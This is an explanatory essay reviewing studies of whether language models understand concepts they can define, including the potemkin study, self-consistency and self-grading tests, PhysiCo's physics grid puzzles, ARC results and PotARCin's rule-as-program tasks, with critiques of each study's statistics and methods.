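Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a test made for people is valid for models if models and people can misunderstand a concept in the same ways (*F*ₗ = *F*ₕ). Strictly, it is enough if every misunderstanding a model might have is also one a person might have. The same condition applies to the describe-and-guess test. A pupil who can explain gravity and later recognise the explanation probably understands it, because few of the misunderstandings pupils have would allow them to do both, but models might have other misunderstandings that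 would.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) provides some evidence on how similar models' misunderstandings are to people's. It compared 142 people with 46 models on everyday questions about cause and effect. People averaged 71%, and models tended to have trouble with the same questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 87%, but their answers resembled people's less closely. The study tested reasoning rather than understanding of concepts, but it suggests that a test designed around human mistakes may be least suitable for the strongest models.

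### From defining a concept to using it

The potemkin study covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined each concept. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% correct. They then tested whether each model could use the concepts it had defined correctly.

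In the classification task, the model had to say whether an example was a true instance of the concept. The literary examples included poems from recent competitions, which the models could not have seen in training. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists decided by majority vote whether each post showed a given bias.

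In the generation task, the model had to write an example that met certain conditions, such as using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In the editing task, it had to change an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. For instance, one haiku's first line was missing everything but its last word, "man". GPT-4o correctly defined a haiku but failed to fill the four-syllable gap correctly.

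The researchers define the potemkin rate as the share of wrong answers a model gives after defining a concept correctly. For the classification task, they doubled this rate so that random yes-or-no guessing would give 1 instead of 0.5. The table shows both the doubled and original rates.

| Model | Classifying, doubled rate | Classifying, share wrong | Generating, share wrong | Editing, share wrong |
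|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All models | 0.55 | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The version in the conference proceedings gives 0.44 as the overall rate for classifying. This must be a mistake, because it is lower than every model's rate. Another version gives 0.55, which matches the average.

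The paper doubles only the error rate for classifying, so the correct error rates are 28%, 40% and 40%. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers and makes them harder to interpret, but it halves all three columns and arrives at 28%, 20% and 20%. The caption of the paper's detailed results mentions doubling only for classifying, and the results are consistent only with that. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL have a rate of 1.00 for generating game theory examples, with a standard error of zero, which means that every attempt had the same result. If the researchers had doubled this rate, the models would have failed only half the time, and the standard error could not be zero.

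Results also varied between subjects. Averaged over the seven models, about 71% of the generated examples were wrong in game theory, 40% in literary techniques and 16% in psychological biases. The game theory tasks were demanding. One required a table of payoffs for two players with three choices each, with 18 different numbers and a set number of Pareto optimal outcomes. An outcome is Pareto optimal if neither player could do better without the other doing worse. A student who understood this could easily get the table wrong if they didn't check each outcome. Game theory also accounts for 630 of the 791 edited answers, so the 40% figure for editing mostly reflects that subject.

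Classification errors were most common for the biases, where about 35% of answers were wrong. Whether someone complaining about a secretive girlfriend shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements with the psychologists.

### Would people do better?

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people, which the LessWrong post regards as a serious gap. Their argument assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it. The post calls this assumption obviously wrong, because students memorise definitions and standard problems to pass exams. Mayer's invented pupil Becky, who can list the parts of a circuit but can't find a fault in one, is an example. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* likewise notes that exams don't always reflect students' true abilities. If many people can define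 a concept but not use it, a definition is not a keystone, and a model that does the same is not failing in an inhuman way.

The researchers partly anticipated this objection. In a further analysis, they required a model to classify up to four examples correctly, as well as define the concept, to pass the keystone. They then counted the concept as understood if the model answered ten more questions correctly. Models understood 19% of the concepts they had passed when the keystone was the definition alone, and 40% when it also included four examples. The researchers call the improvement modest, although the share roughly doubled. Ten out of ten is also a strict standard, since a model with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly would achieve it only about 60% of the time.

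To show that the tasks were not too hard for people, the researchers give examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. Some are convincing. For example, GPT-4o correctly states that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, then fails to name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any length between 5 and 9 would work. But a selection of striking mistakes can't show how often people would fail the same tasks, and the triangle rule isn't among the 32 concepts.

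The post's author guesses that people would not be wrong 20% to 30% of the time, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. The actual error rates for generating and editing were twice what the post assumed, so this evidence is stronger than its author thought, though many people might also fail the game theory tasks. The study establishes that these models have a large gap between defining a concept and using it, but not that the gap is unique to models.

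The gap between defining a concept and using it matters for the describe-and-guess test, even if people have it too. A model that correctly defines a haiku by its syllables would almost certainly recognise the definition with the name removed, and so pass the test, even if it couldn't complete a haiku.

### Judging its own examples

A model that misuses a concept may have a wrong but stable idea of it, or it may apply different ideas at different times. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts. Each model then judged, in a separate query, whether each text it had written was an example. For instance, a model asked for a slant rhyme, in which the sounds are similar but not identical, might offer "time" and "mine". It contradicts itself if it later denies that this pair is a slant rhyme.

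The incoherence score is twice the share of contradictions. If *a* is the share of its own examples that a model rejects and *b* is the share of its own non-examples that it accepts, then

incoherence = 2 × (*a* + *b*)/2 = *a* + *b*

because there are equally many of each. A model that guessed at random, or always said yes, would score 1. The table also gives the results of a second experiment, in which the models graded their own answers to questions. The researchers call its score a lower bound on the potemkin rate, and they doubled it in the same way.

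| Model | Incoherence | Self-graded "lower bound" |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| All models | 0.22 | 0.62 |

GPT-4o's judgements contradicted its own examples in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini's did in fewer than 2%. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, where 1 is chance level, so its judgements agreed with its own examples no more often than random guesses would have.

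Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins come from incoherence as well as from wrong ideas. This fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet well. The other five models given both tests had incoherence scores of 0.19 or less, but their error rates when classifying other people's examples, multiplied by two, were 0.47 or more. Inconsistent use of a concept probably doesn't explain most of their errors.

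Incoherence also complicates the formal framework, in which a model has a single interpretation *f* that gives each text one fixed value. A model that writes "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme and then rejects the pair has no such *f*, because its answer depends on whether it is writing the example or judging it.

### Grading its own answers

The second experiment begins with a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. If the model answers correctly, it writes five more questions on the same concept and answers them. It also rewrites each answer to include a subtle error that someone who knew the concept would notice. The model then grades both versions of each answer in separate queries. The researchers count a potemkin whenever the model rejects an answer that was meant to be right or accepts one that was meant to be wrong.

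Unlike *Explain-Query-Test*, this procedure has no answer key for the new questions, so the model grades each answer afresh.

In the paper's example, a Claude model correctly says that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then writes a question about two people at a family reunion. The grandfather of one person's father was the brother of the grandfather of the other person's mother. The model answers that the two are third cousins, but later grades this answer as wrong.

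The answer was right, and the model made its mistake when grading it. The two brothers are the great-grandfathers of the people at the reunion, so the nearest shared ancestors are the brothers' parents, one generation further back than for second cousins.

Mancoridis and colleagues count such cases too, which is why they call the score a lower bound. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong, so the model has made a mistake. If the model accepts a wrong answer, it has made two mistakes but the procedure counts none. The true rate of mistakes should therefore be at least as high as the rate of disagreement.

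The logic is sound for ordinary answers, but it puts a limit on mistakes of any kind, not only misunderstandings of the concept. Someone could know exactly what third cousins are and still lose count of the generations. The model's own questions may also be ambiguous or have no right answer. The grading prompt accepts an answer only if the reasoning is completely correct, so a strict grader may reject a correct answer because its explanation is poorly worded.

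The argument is weaker for answers with planted errors. If the rewritten answer is still correct, a grader that accepts it is right, but the procedure counts a potemkin. The model failed to plant an error, which may have little to do with whether it understands the concept. The prompt also allows the model to leave an answer unchanged if it is already wrong, so a model that mistakes a correct answer for a wrong one may return it unchanged.

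This score is also doubled, so an average of 0.62 means that the models disagreed with the expected grade 31% of the time. If the lower-bound argument holds, at least 31% of the graded answers involved a mistake.

### Why o3-mini agrees with its examples but not its grades

OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest incoherence score, 0.03, but scored 0.66 on the test where it graded its own answers. The LessWrong post notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were more coherent than comparable models but didn't have lower potemkin rates, and asks why. Across the nine models, the two scores have a correlation of about −0.5. With so few models this could be chance, but the two tests clearly don't measure the same thing.

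The planted errors are the most likely explanation. As with incoherence, the doubled score is the share of correct answers that the model rejects plus the share of planted errors that it misses. A model that accepted all of its correct answers and missed 66% of the planted errors would score 0.66. The researchers report only the total, so we can't tell whether this happened without seeing the two shares separately.

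Missing a planted error is different from failing to recognise an example, because the prompt requires planted errors to be subtle. When o3-mini writes an example and a non-example of a slant rhyme, it can use clear cases that are easy to tell apart later. A more capable model may write subtler errors, making its own test harder. A general habit of saying yes can't explain the missed errors, because the correct answer was no for half of the incoherence test, and o3-mini got nearly all of that test right.

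Reasoning can also make a model more likely to accept a flawed text. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models definitions of technical terms, some with essential information removed. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one other model rejected. In some of these cases a reasoning model supplied the missing information itself, and in others it noticed a possible problem and then dismissed it. If o3-mini did the same with its own altered answers, it would have corrected the errors as it read and graded the answers as correct.

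### The consistency dilemma

Self-agreement has practical uses, since many systems have a model check its own work. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether models that agree with themselves more are also safer. They ran 12 tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 491 concepts from five benchmarks, and collected 3,951 results.

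In each test, the model writes something with a certain property and then, in a new query, has to confirm that property. Two of the tests alter a multiple-choice question. For example, the model changes a question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then has to choose that option. The other ten end in a yes or no. Because chance agreement differs between tests, the researchers convert the observed agreement *p* into

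(*p* − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₀)

where *p*₀ is the agreement expected from guessing. Perfect agreement gives 1, guessing gives 0, and a negative score means less agreement than guessing would produce. The table shows the average over all models for six of the tests.

| What the model writes | What it then has to confirm | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| An example with at least one false attribute | The example lacks a listed attribute | 0.91 |
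| An example of the concept | The example is valid | 0.89 |
| A non-example | The example is invalid | 0.67 |
| A list of examples | All of them are valid | 0.60 |
| A right answer with wrong reasoning | The answer is right and the reasoning wrong | 0.58 |
| A right answer with incomplete reasoning | The reasoning is incomplete | −0.08 |

For a yes-or-no test, this score is 1 minus the incoherence score. The tests with a single example or non-example average 0.78, which corresponds to an incoherence score of 0.22, the same as the average in the 2025 study. Models may still have improved, because the newer prompts asked for examples that aren't in textbooks, which are harder to judge. GPT-4o, the least coherent model in the 2025 study, came close to full agreement on several of the newer tests, so the score depends heavily on the choice of prompts and concepts.

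Some models tended to favour one answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 39% of the attribute lists it had written to be true, but rejected all of those it had written to contain an error, so it seems to have been biased towards rejecting lists. Mistral Large classified only 28% of its own non-examples as non-examples.

The wording of the tests makes such habits hard to separate from consistency. In all ten yes-or-no tests, "yes" is the consistent answer, because the question for a non-example is whether it is an invalid example. A model that always output "yes" would therefore get a perfect score. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that separating this tendency from consistency needs more work.

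The test of incomplete reasoning has a further problem. Its prompt includes a sample answer to a question asking which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime. The answer given is 11, because it is the only one not divisible by 2 or 3. The researchers call this reasoning incomplete because it doesn't rule out divisibility by 5, but it is complete, since every composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3. A model that judged it complete would be correct, but the test would count the model as inconsistent.

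To measure safety, Mancoridis and Hitzig used 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes that AI systems had made in medical conversations. They measured how often each model repeated these mistakes in similar situations. In one case, a patient with heart disease reports chest tightness and wonders whether it is anxiety. The model replies that the symptoms fit anxiety, then lists warning signs that need urgent care. Clinicians considered this a mistake because the model put anxiety before the urgent safety advice.

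For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, the researchers related the share of mistakes repeated, *Y*, to the model's accuracy on medical exam questions, *A*, and its self-agreement, *C*:

E[*Y*] = logit⁻¹(*β*₀ + *β*₁*A* + *β*₂*C*)

The function logit⁻¹ keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. The estimate of *β*₂ was 1.116, so more self-agreement went with more mistakes. An increase in *C* of 0.21, one standard deviation, multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by about 1.26. This would raise a model's rate of repeated mistakes from 30% to about 35%, for example. Better exam results went with fewer mistakes, as one would expect.

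Self-agreement is useful in automated systems, but the models that have more of it also repeat more mistakes, which the researchers call the consistency dilemma. The evidence for it is limited. The analysis covers 440 model-concept pairs, but the link is between models, and only about nine models remained after the researchers had to leave out Gemini 3. When they allowed for results from the same model being related, the *p*-value rose from less than one in a million to 0.036. Within a single model, self-agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (*β*₂ = 0.147, *p* = 0.66). That comparison is noisy, because the researchers seem to have run each test only once per pair, but it doesn't support the idea that consistency itself causes mistakes.

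The result also depends on the flawed test of incomplete reasoning. Without it, *β*₂ falls to 0.617 and is no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.24). The direction of the effect is odd, because a model counts as consistent on this test if it identifies its reasoning as incomplete, and one would expect such a model to leave out fewer safety warnings, not more. A tendency to agree, which Mancoridis and Hitzig did not test for, could explain both results. A model with this tendency would confirm that its reasoning was incomplete, and might leave out a safety warning because it agrees with a patient who thinks the problem is anxiety.

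### How a model can agree with itself and be wrong

Logically, a model can agree with its own examples and still be wrong. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) defines a model as consistent if, as a judge, it accepts exactly the responses it believes to be valid and, as a writer, it produces only those responses. The definition doesn't require these beliefs to be true.

Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables meets this definition perfectly, because they write poems with that pattern, later accept them as haiku and reject all others. A model that has swapped fission and fusion likewise passes the describe-and-guess test, because it makes the same mistake when describing and when guessing.

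How often a model contradicts itself depends on whether its errors as a writer and as a judge coincide. Suppose a model gets 30% of yes-or-no cases wrong in each role. It contradicts itself when it is wrong in exactly one role. If the errors are independent, this happens in 42% of cases (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). If it makes the same errors in both roles, it never contradicts itself, although it is still wrong 30% of the time.

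How far the two roles differ may depend on the model's training data. In experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* found a gap between a model's ability to produce facts and its ability to check them, but only when its exposure to those facts in training fell within a certain range.

A model can agree with all its own examples and still be inaccurate on other people's writing. In the 2025 study, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 110 examples and non-examples of psychological biases and later judged every one as it had intended. On the Reddit posts, its judgements about the same biases differed from the psychologists' about 41% of the time. Llama 3.3 also never contradicted itself on the biases, but it disagreed with the psychologists about 31% of the posts. Some of these disagreements may be the psychologists' errors, and a real person's complaint is harder to classify than an example written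 to illustrate a bias. A model that chooses its own examples can avoid such difficult cases.

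## The same concepts shown as grids

In PhysiCo's grid tasks, the main part of *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder*, the researchers supply the examples as small grids of coloured squares instead of letting models choose their own.

### Gravity in coloured squares

The format comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, one before and one after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. PhysiCo keeps the pairs, but the model sees three of them and chooses the physical concept they illustrate from four options.

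The simplest gravity drawing shows an apple falling from a tree. A harder one illustrates the inverse square law, by which the pull between two bodies weakens with the square of the distance between them. Another shows a parabola, the path of a thrown object, which involves inertia as well as gravity. Models that accept images get the grid in colour, while text-only models get rows of digits in which 0 stands for black, 2 for red and so on. Neither version includes the familiar sentence about the apple, so a model can't match that sentence to the word "gravity".

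The items form three sets of 200. Five annotators drew the pairs for the core development and test sets. For the third, the associative set, annotators went through 500 existing ARC puzzles and picked those that reminded them of a physical concept. Gravity appears in the development and associative sets but not in the core test set, which covers concepts such as friction, the Doppler effect and the Bernoulli effect.

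The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Chance level is 25%.

| Solver | Form of the grids | Core test set | Associative set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | digits | 24.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4 | digits | 28.2 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | digits | 29.5 | 55.0 |
| o3-mini | digits | 46.5 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o | images | 45.2 | 36.5 |
| o1 | images | 42.5 | 34.5 |
| People | same items | 89.5 | 77.8 |

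GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing on the core test set. GPT-4 scored 3.2 points above chance, which could be luck, because the standard error for 200 guesses is about 3 points. The two models had named the concepts from their own descriptions 96.0% and 99.8% of the time.

### Does the gap show parroting?

The researchers conclude that the models can describe and recognise the concepts in words because they have memorised a great deal of text, but lack the deeper understanding that the grids require. Their main example is GPT-3.5, which did about as well as GPT-4 with words but was close to random guessing on the grids.

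The results clearly support one part of this conclusion. A near-perfect self-play score did not predict success on the grids, so it did not mean that the models could recognise the concepts in every form.

It is harder to conclude from a wrong answer that a model lacks the concept. To solve an item, the model has to read six grids, find what the three changes have in common, recognise what the drawing represents, and match that to one of the options. Only the last two steps require physics. A person who understands refraction might not recognise it in a few dozen coloured squares, and would find it even harder to recognise in rows of digits.

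The human scores leave the question open. Three people who had not helped to design the tasks answered each item, and they could ask GPT-4o to define any concept they found unclear. They did this mainly on the core test set, where they still scored 89.5%. This supports the researchers' case because it suggests that a person can recognise a concept in a drawing from a verbal definition, whereas GPT-4o could define the concept but not recognise it. But it also suggests that people contributed skill with pictures and analogies rather than knowledge of physics.

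The results for individual concepts fit the researchers' conclusion less well. The table shows percentages for six concepts from the development set, each with ten items.

| Concept | GPT-4, digits | GPT-4o, images | o1, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 60.0 | 33.3 | 80.0 |
| Inertia | 80.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Buoyancy | 43.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Refraction | 20.0 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| Communicating vessels | 3.3 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
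| Move | 96.7 | 86.7 | 30.0 |

The differences between these scores are more likely to arise because some drawings are easier to read as digits and others as pictures than because of differences in understanding, though the models differ too. If the scores measured understanding, GPT-4 would understand inertia but not refraction, and GPT-4o the reverse. o1 almost certainly knows what moving is, despite scoring 30% on "move", and may have chosen a more specific option. Several scores are also far below chance, so the model must regularly have chosen some wrong option over the right one.

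### What the controls leave open

To address the objection that their test measures familiarity with grids, the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe the objects in 60 pairs of grids and say which had changed in colour, shape or position. Three annotators checked the answers, and an answer counted as correct only if every detail was right. GPT-4o was correct 86.7% of the time, far above its score on the concepts.

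That figure equals 52 out of 60, so it probably counts whole pairs. Each item has three pairs, so if errors were independent, GPT-4o would read all three correctly in about 65% of items (0.867³). A model that understood every concept but guessed whenever it misread a pair would then score about 74% (0.65 + 0.35/4). GPT-4o scored 52.3% on the development set and 45.2% on the test set, so misreading can explain only part of the gap between GPT-4o's scores and the human scores.

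The rest could still come from rule-finding. Someone may see that a red square moved down in one pair and a blue one moved left in another without seeing what the two changes have in common. When the researchers had GPT-4o describe the objects before answering, its development score was 50.7%, slightly lower than without this step. Having it describe each of the four concepts first lowered the score to 46.0%. GPT-4o evidently had trouble connecting the grids with its knowledge of the concepts, though these results don't show why.

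The check also covered only GPT-4o, which saw the grids as images. The contrast between words and grids was sharpest for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which received the grids as digits, and the researchers did not test how well those two models could read grids in that form.

The researchers then tried to make models more familiar with the format. GPT-4's score on the development set fell from 41.3% to 39.5% when the prompt included three solved items about other concepts, and to 32.8% with nine. They also trained Mistral and Llama-3 further, either on 3,000 artificial pairs of grids, with questions about size and position, or on ARC. Both models still scored between 20.9% and 25.5%, which is about chance. These were the two smallest models in the study and had started at chance, so their failure is weak evidence about what a larger model could learn. The training also tests the objection only if it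 made the models better at reading grids.

A last control used the same concepts in both training and testing. The researchers took 80 associative items and gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o nine core examples of the concepts among the options. Accuracy fell by about three points for both models. Llama-3's accuracy fell by about one point after training on the core set. The researchers see this as further evidence of parroting, because the models seemed to have picked up superficial features of the examples. With 80 items, however, the standard error is more than five points, so the falls may be due to chance. It is clearer that accuracy did not rise much. But the annotators drew the core items to illustrate physics, whereas the associative grids come from puzzles that Chollet designed for another purpose, so two drawings of "reflection" may have little in common.

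DeepSeek-R1's results suggest another cause of failure. The model scored much higher on the associative set (55.0%) than on the core test set (29.5%), although people found the associative set harder. The researchers found that it looked for an exact rule that would predict every square of the second grid. ARC puzzles have such a rule, but most of the core drawings do not, just as a sketch of a falling apple does not determine where the apple lands. The researchers think better instructions could help. If so, some of DeepSeek-R1's errors came from misunderstanding the task rather than the physics.

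The associative set's answer key records what a puzzle reminded an annotator of, and another sensible person might think of something else. The researchers had people check part of the set and mark the items for which none of the four options seemed adequate. They marked 10.4%, and human accuracy on those items was 33.3%. If that part is typical, people scored (77.8 − 0.104 × 33.3)/0.896, or about 83%, on the remaining items. The marked items therefore account for less than half of the difference in human accuracy between this set and the core test set. People may also have disagreed about many of the other items, and some model answers counted as wrong may be reasonable associations.

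### Later models and grid puzzles

The newest models in the PhysiCo study date from early 2025, and nobody seems to have published results for later ones. Models have meanwhile become very good at grid puzzles in general. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original ARC (now called ARC-AGI-1), the best commercial model scored 37.6% in December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. Both figures come from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, and the second is cited in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In the foundation's contest for systems that run offline, the winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

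The grid format is therefore no longer a general obstacle, which makes PhysiCo more informative than it was in 2025. If GPT-6.2 Astra took the test and failed, few people would blame its ability to read grids or find rules, and not connecting the drawing with the concept would become a likelier explanation.

Its ARC score doesn't show that it would pass, though. Solving an ARC puzzle means producing the next grid, while PhysiCo requires naming a concept. A program can contain nothing that corresponds to gravity and still move every coloured block down until it meets another block. Some of the best ARC systems use programs much like this. In Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, a team of model-driven agents wrote, tested and revised programs that transform grids. The system scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

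*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) gives a further reason to treat the two skills separately. It examined how models internally represent puzzles built around concepts such as "inside and outside", with several rules for each concept. The models' internal patterns reflected the operations a puzzle required more than the concept it illustrated.

Scores also still depend heavily on how the tester presents a puzzle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on this interactive successor to ARC-AGI-2 with the standard software, which carried forward only the notes the model selected. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A low score on PhysiCo could likewise reflect the set-up more than the model's understanding of physics.

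*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) is the closest thing to an updated PhysiCo. It presents everyday objects and physical phenomena, such as cats, levers and melting ice, as 200 ARC puzzles. In one, ice melts only where it touches hot water, and the number of water squares afterwards equals the number of ice and hot water squares before. Solvers have to produce the final grid, as in ARC. People got 58% exactly right in a single attempt. GPT-5.2 solved 48% in at least one of twelve attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 7%.

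Chen and colleagues also asked what each puzzle represented. Among people, valid interpretations and correct grids were moderately correlated (0.39). On the pulley puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro recognised the pulley every time and solved 67%, while GPT-5.2 never recognised it and solved none. There may have been very few pulley puzzles, since 67% could be two out of three. Still, GPT-5.2 could very probably have defined a pulley.

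A solver can also get a puzzle right without knowing the concept behind it. One puzzle illustrates Kepler's second law, by which the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The swept area is purple, and anyone who notices that the number of purple squares stays the same can find the answer without having heard of Kepler. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against confusing the concept behind a puzzle with the ability the puzzle tests. PhysiCo avoids this problem by asking for the concept's name.

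### Definitions that run as programs

PhysiCo compares descriptions in words with recognition in grids, so it changes the medium along with the task. A cleaner comparison would use grids for both. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) came closer to this by having models state a puzzle's rule in words alongside their answer and scoring both. However, judging whether a sentence captures the intended rule takes some interpretation. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) removed most of this by asking for the rule as a computer program.

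In one puzzle from the original ARC, each grid has three rows of three squares, with one grey square in every row. The position of the grey square determines the colour that the whole row takes on. After seeing the example pairs, the model has to do five things, each in a new conversation:

- write a program that applies the rule to any such grid;
- say which of five new pairs follow the rule;
- invent a new pair that follows it;
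- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a finished grid to a starting grid that would produce it.

The researchers run the model's program on the puzzle's own examples, about 250 stored and 50 freshly generated. A second program, which implements the intended rule, checks the other answers. A definition that was vague or written in a private code would fail. A model that swapped two colours in its definition could not make up for the error by swapping them back later, which is what the model that confuses fission and fusion does in self-play.

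The table shows the percentage of puzzles on which each model produced the right grid in the ordinary ARC task and the percentage on which it passed all five new tasks. P-ARC is a set of 50 new puzzles that Beger and colleagues made for the study.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1, ordinary task | ARC-AGI-1, all five tasks | P-ARC, ordinary task | P-ARC, all five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 45.0 | 4.0 |
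| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 31.0 | 6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 24.0 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 17.0 | 2.0 |

Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passed each task 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. But the tasks also separate models that score similarly on ordinary puzzles. Gemini and Claude differ by 1.5 points on the ordinary ARC-AGI-1 task and by about 20 points on passing all five. On one puzzle, GPT-5.4 produced the right grid and then failed every other task. As in the potemkin study, there are no human scores for comparison. The researchers kept a P-ARC puzzle if at least one team member other than its author could produce the right grid, and did not test people on the other tasks.

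Beger and colleagues then used each model's program to check the model's other answers. When both the program and the other answer were correct, the two agreed 99.1% of the time on ARC-AGI-1 and 94.0% on P-ARC. When only the program was correct, they agreed 21.1% and 17.1% of the time. The researchers conclude that models often contradict a rule they have correctly written down.

The low percentages are less striking than they look, because a program that follows the true rule on every grid cannot agree with an answer that breaks it. If all the programs were perfect, agreement with wrong answers would be 0%. The actual figures are higher because the researchers counted a program as correct here if it passed the puzzle's own examples, and some of these programs fail on other grids. On P-ARC, 128 programs met this standard, but only 67 passed the full check.

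The error rate on the other tasks among models with a correct program is more informative. By the paper's counts, these models went wrong on ARC-AGI-1 in 7% of single yes-or-no judgements, 16% of invented pairs and 10% of attempts to work backwards. On P-ARC the figures were 19%, 40% and 30%. Models with a correct definition therefore usually applied it correctly to familiar puzzles, but were much less reliable on new ones.

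These results answer the main objection to PhysiCo better than its own controls do. A model that wrote a correct program must have read the example grids and found a rule that fits them, so trouble with either step can't explain why it later misapplied the rule. The results also rule out one harmless explanation of the errors, that the model consistently followed a slightly different rule of its own, because its program would then have given the same wrong answers.

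These results do not show that the model lacked the concept when it made the mistake. Each task starts in a new conversation, so the model has to find the rule again without seeing its program, and it may find a different one. It also has to apply the rule square by square and could get a square wrong, just as someone who can write a correct program for long division can make a mistake when dividing by hand.

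Beger and colleagues tested how much of the inconsistency is due to unreliability, using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given each of the five tasks again, and in 20.2% when given a single task five times. Varying the task therefore exposed failures more often than repeating it, but repetition alone would have revealed most of them.

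More reasoning also helps. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five tasks on 37.6% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when it could reason before answering and on 21.8% when it could not. The researchers generally used low reasoning settings to save money, so the same models might have done better at higher settings.
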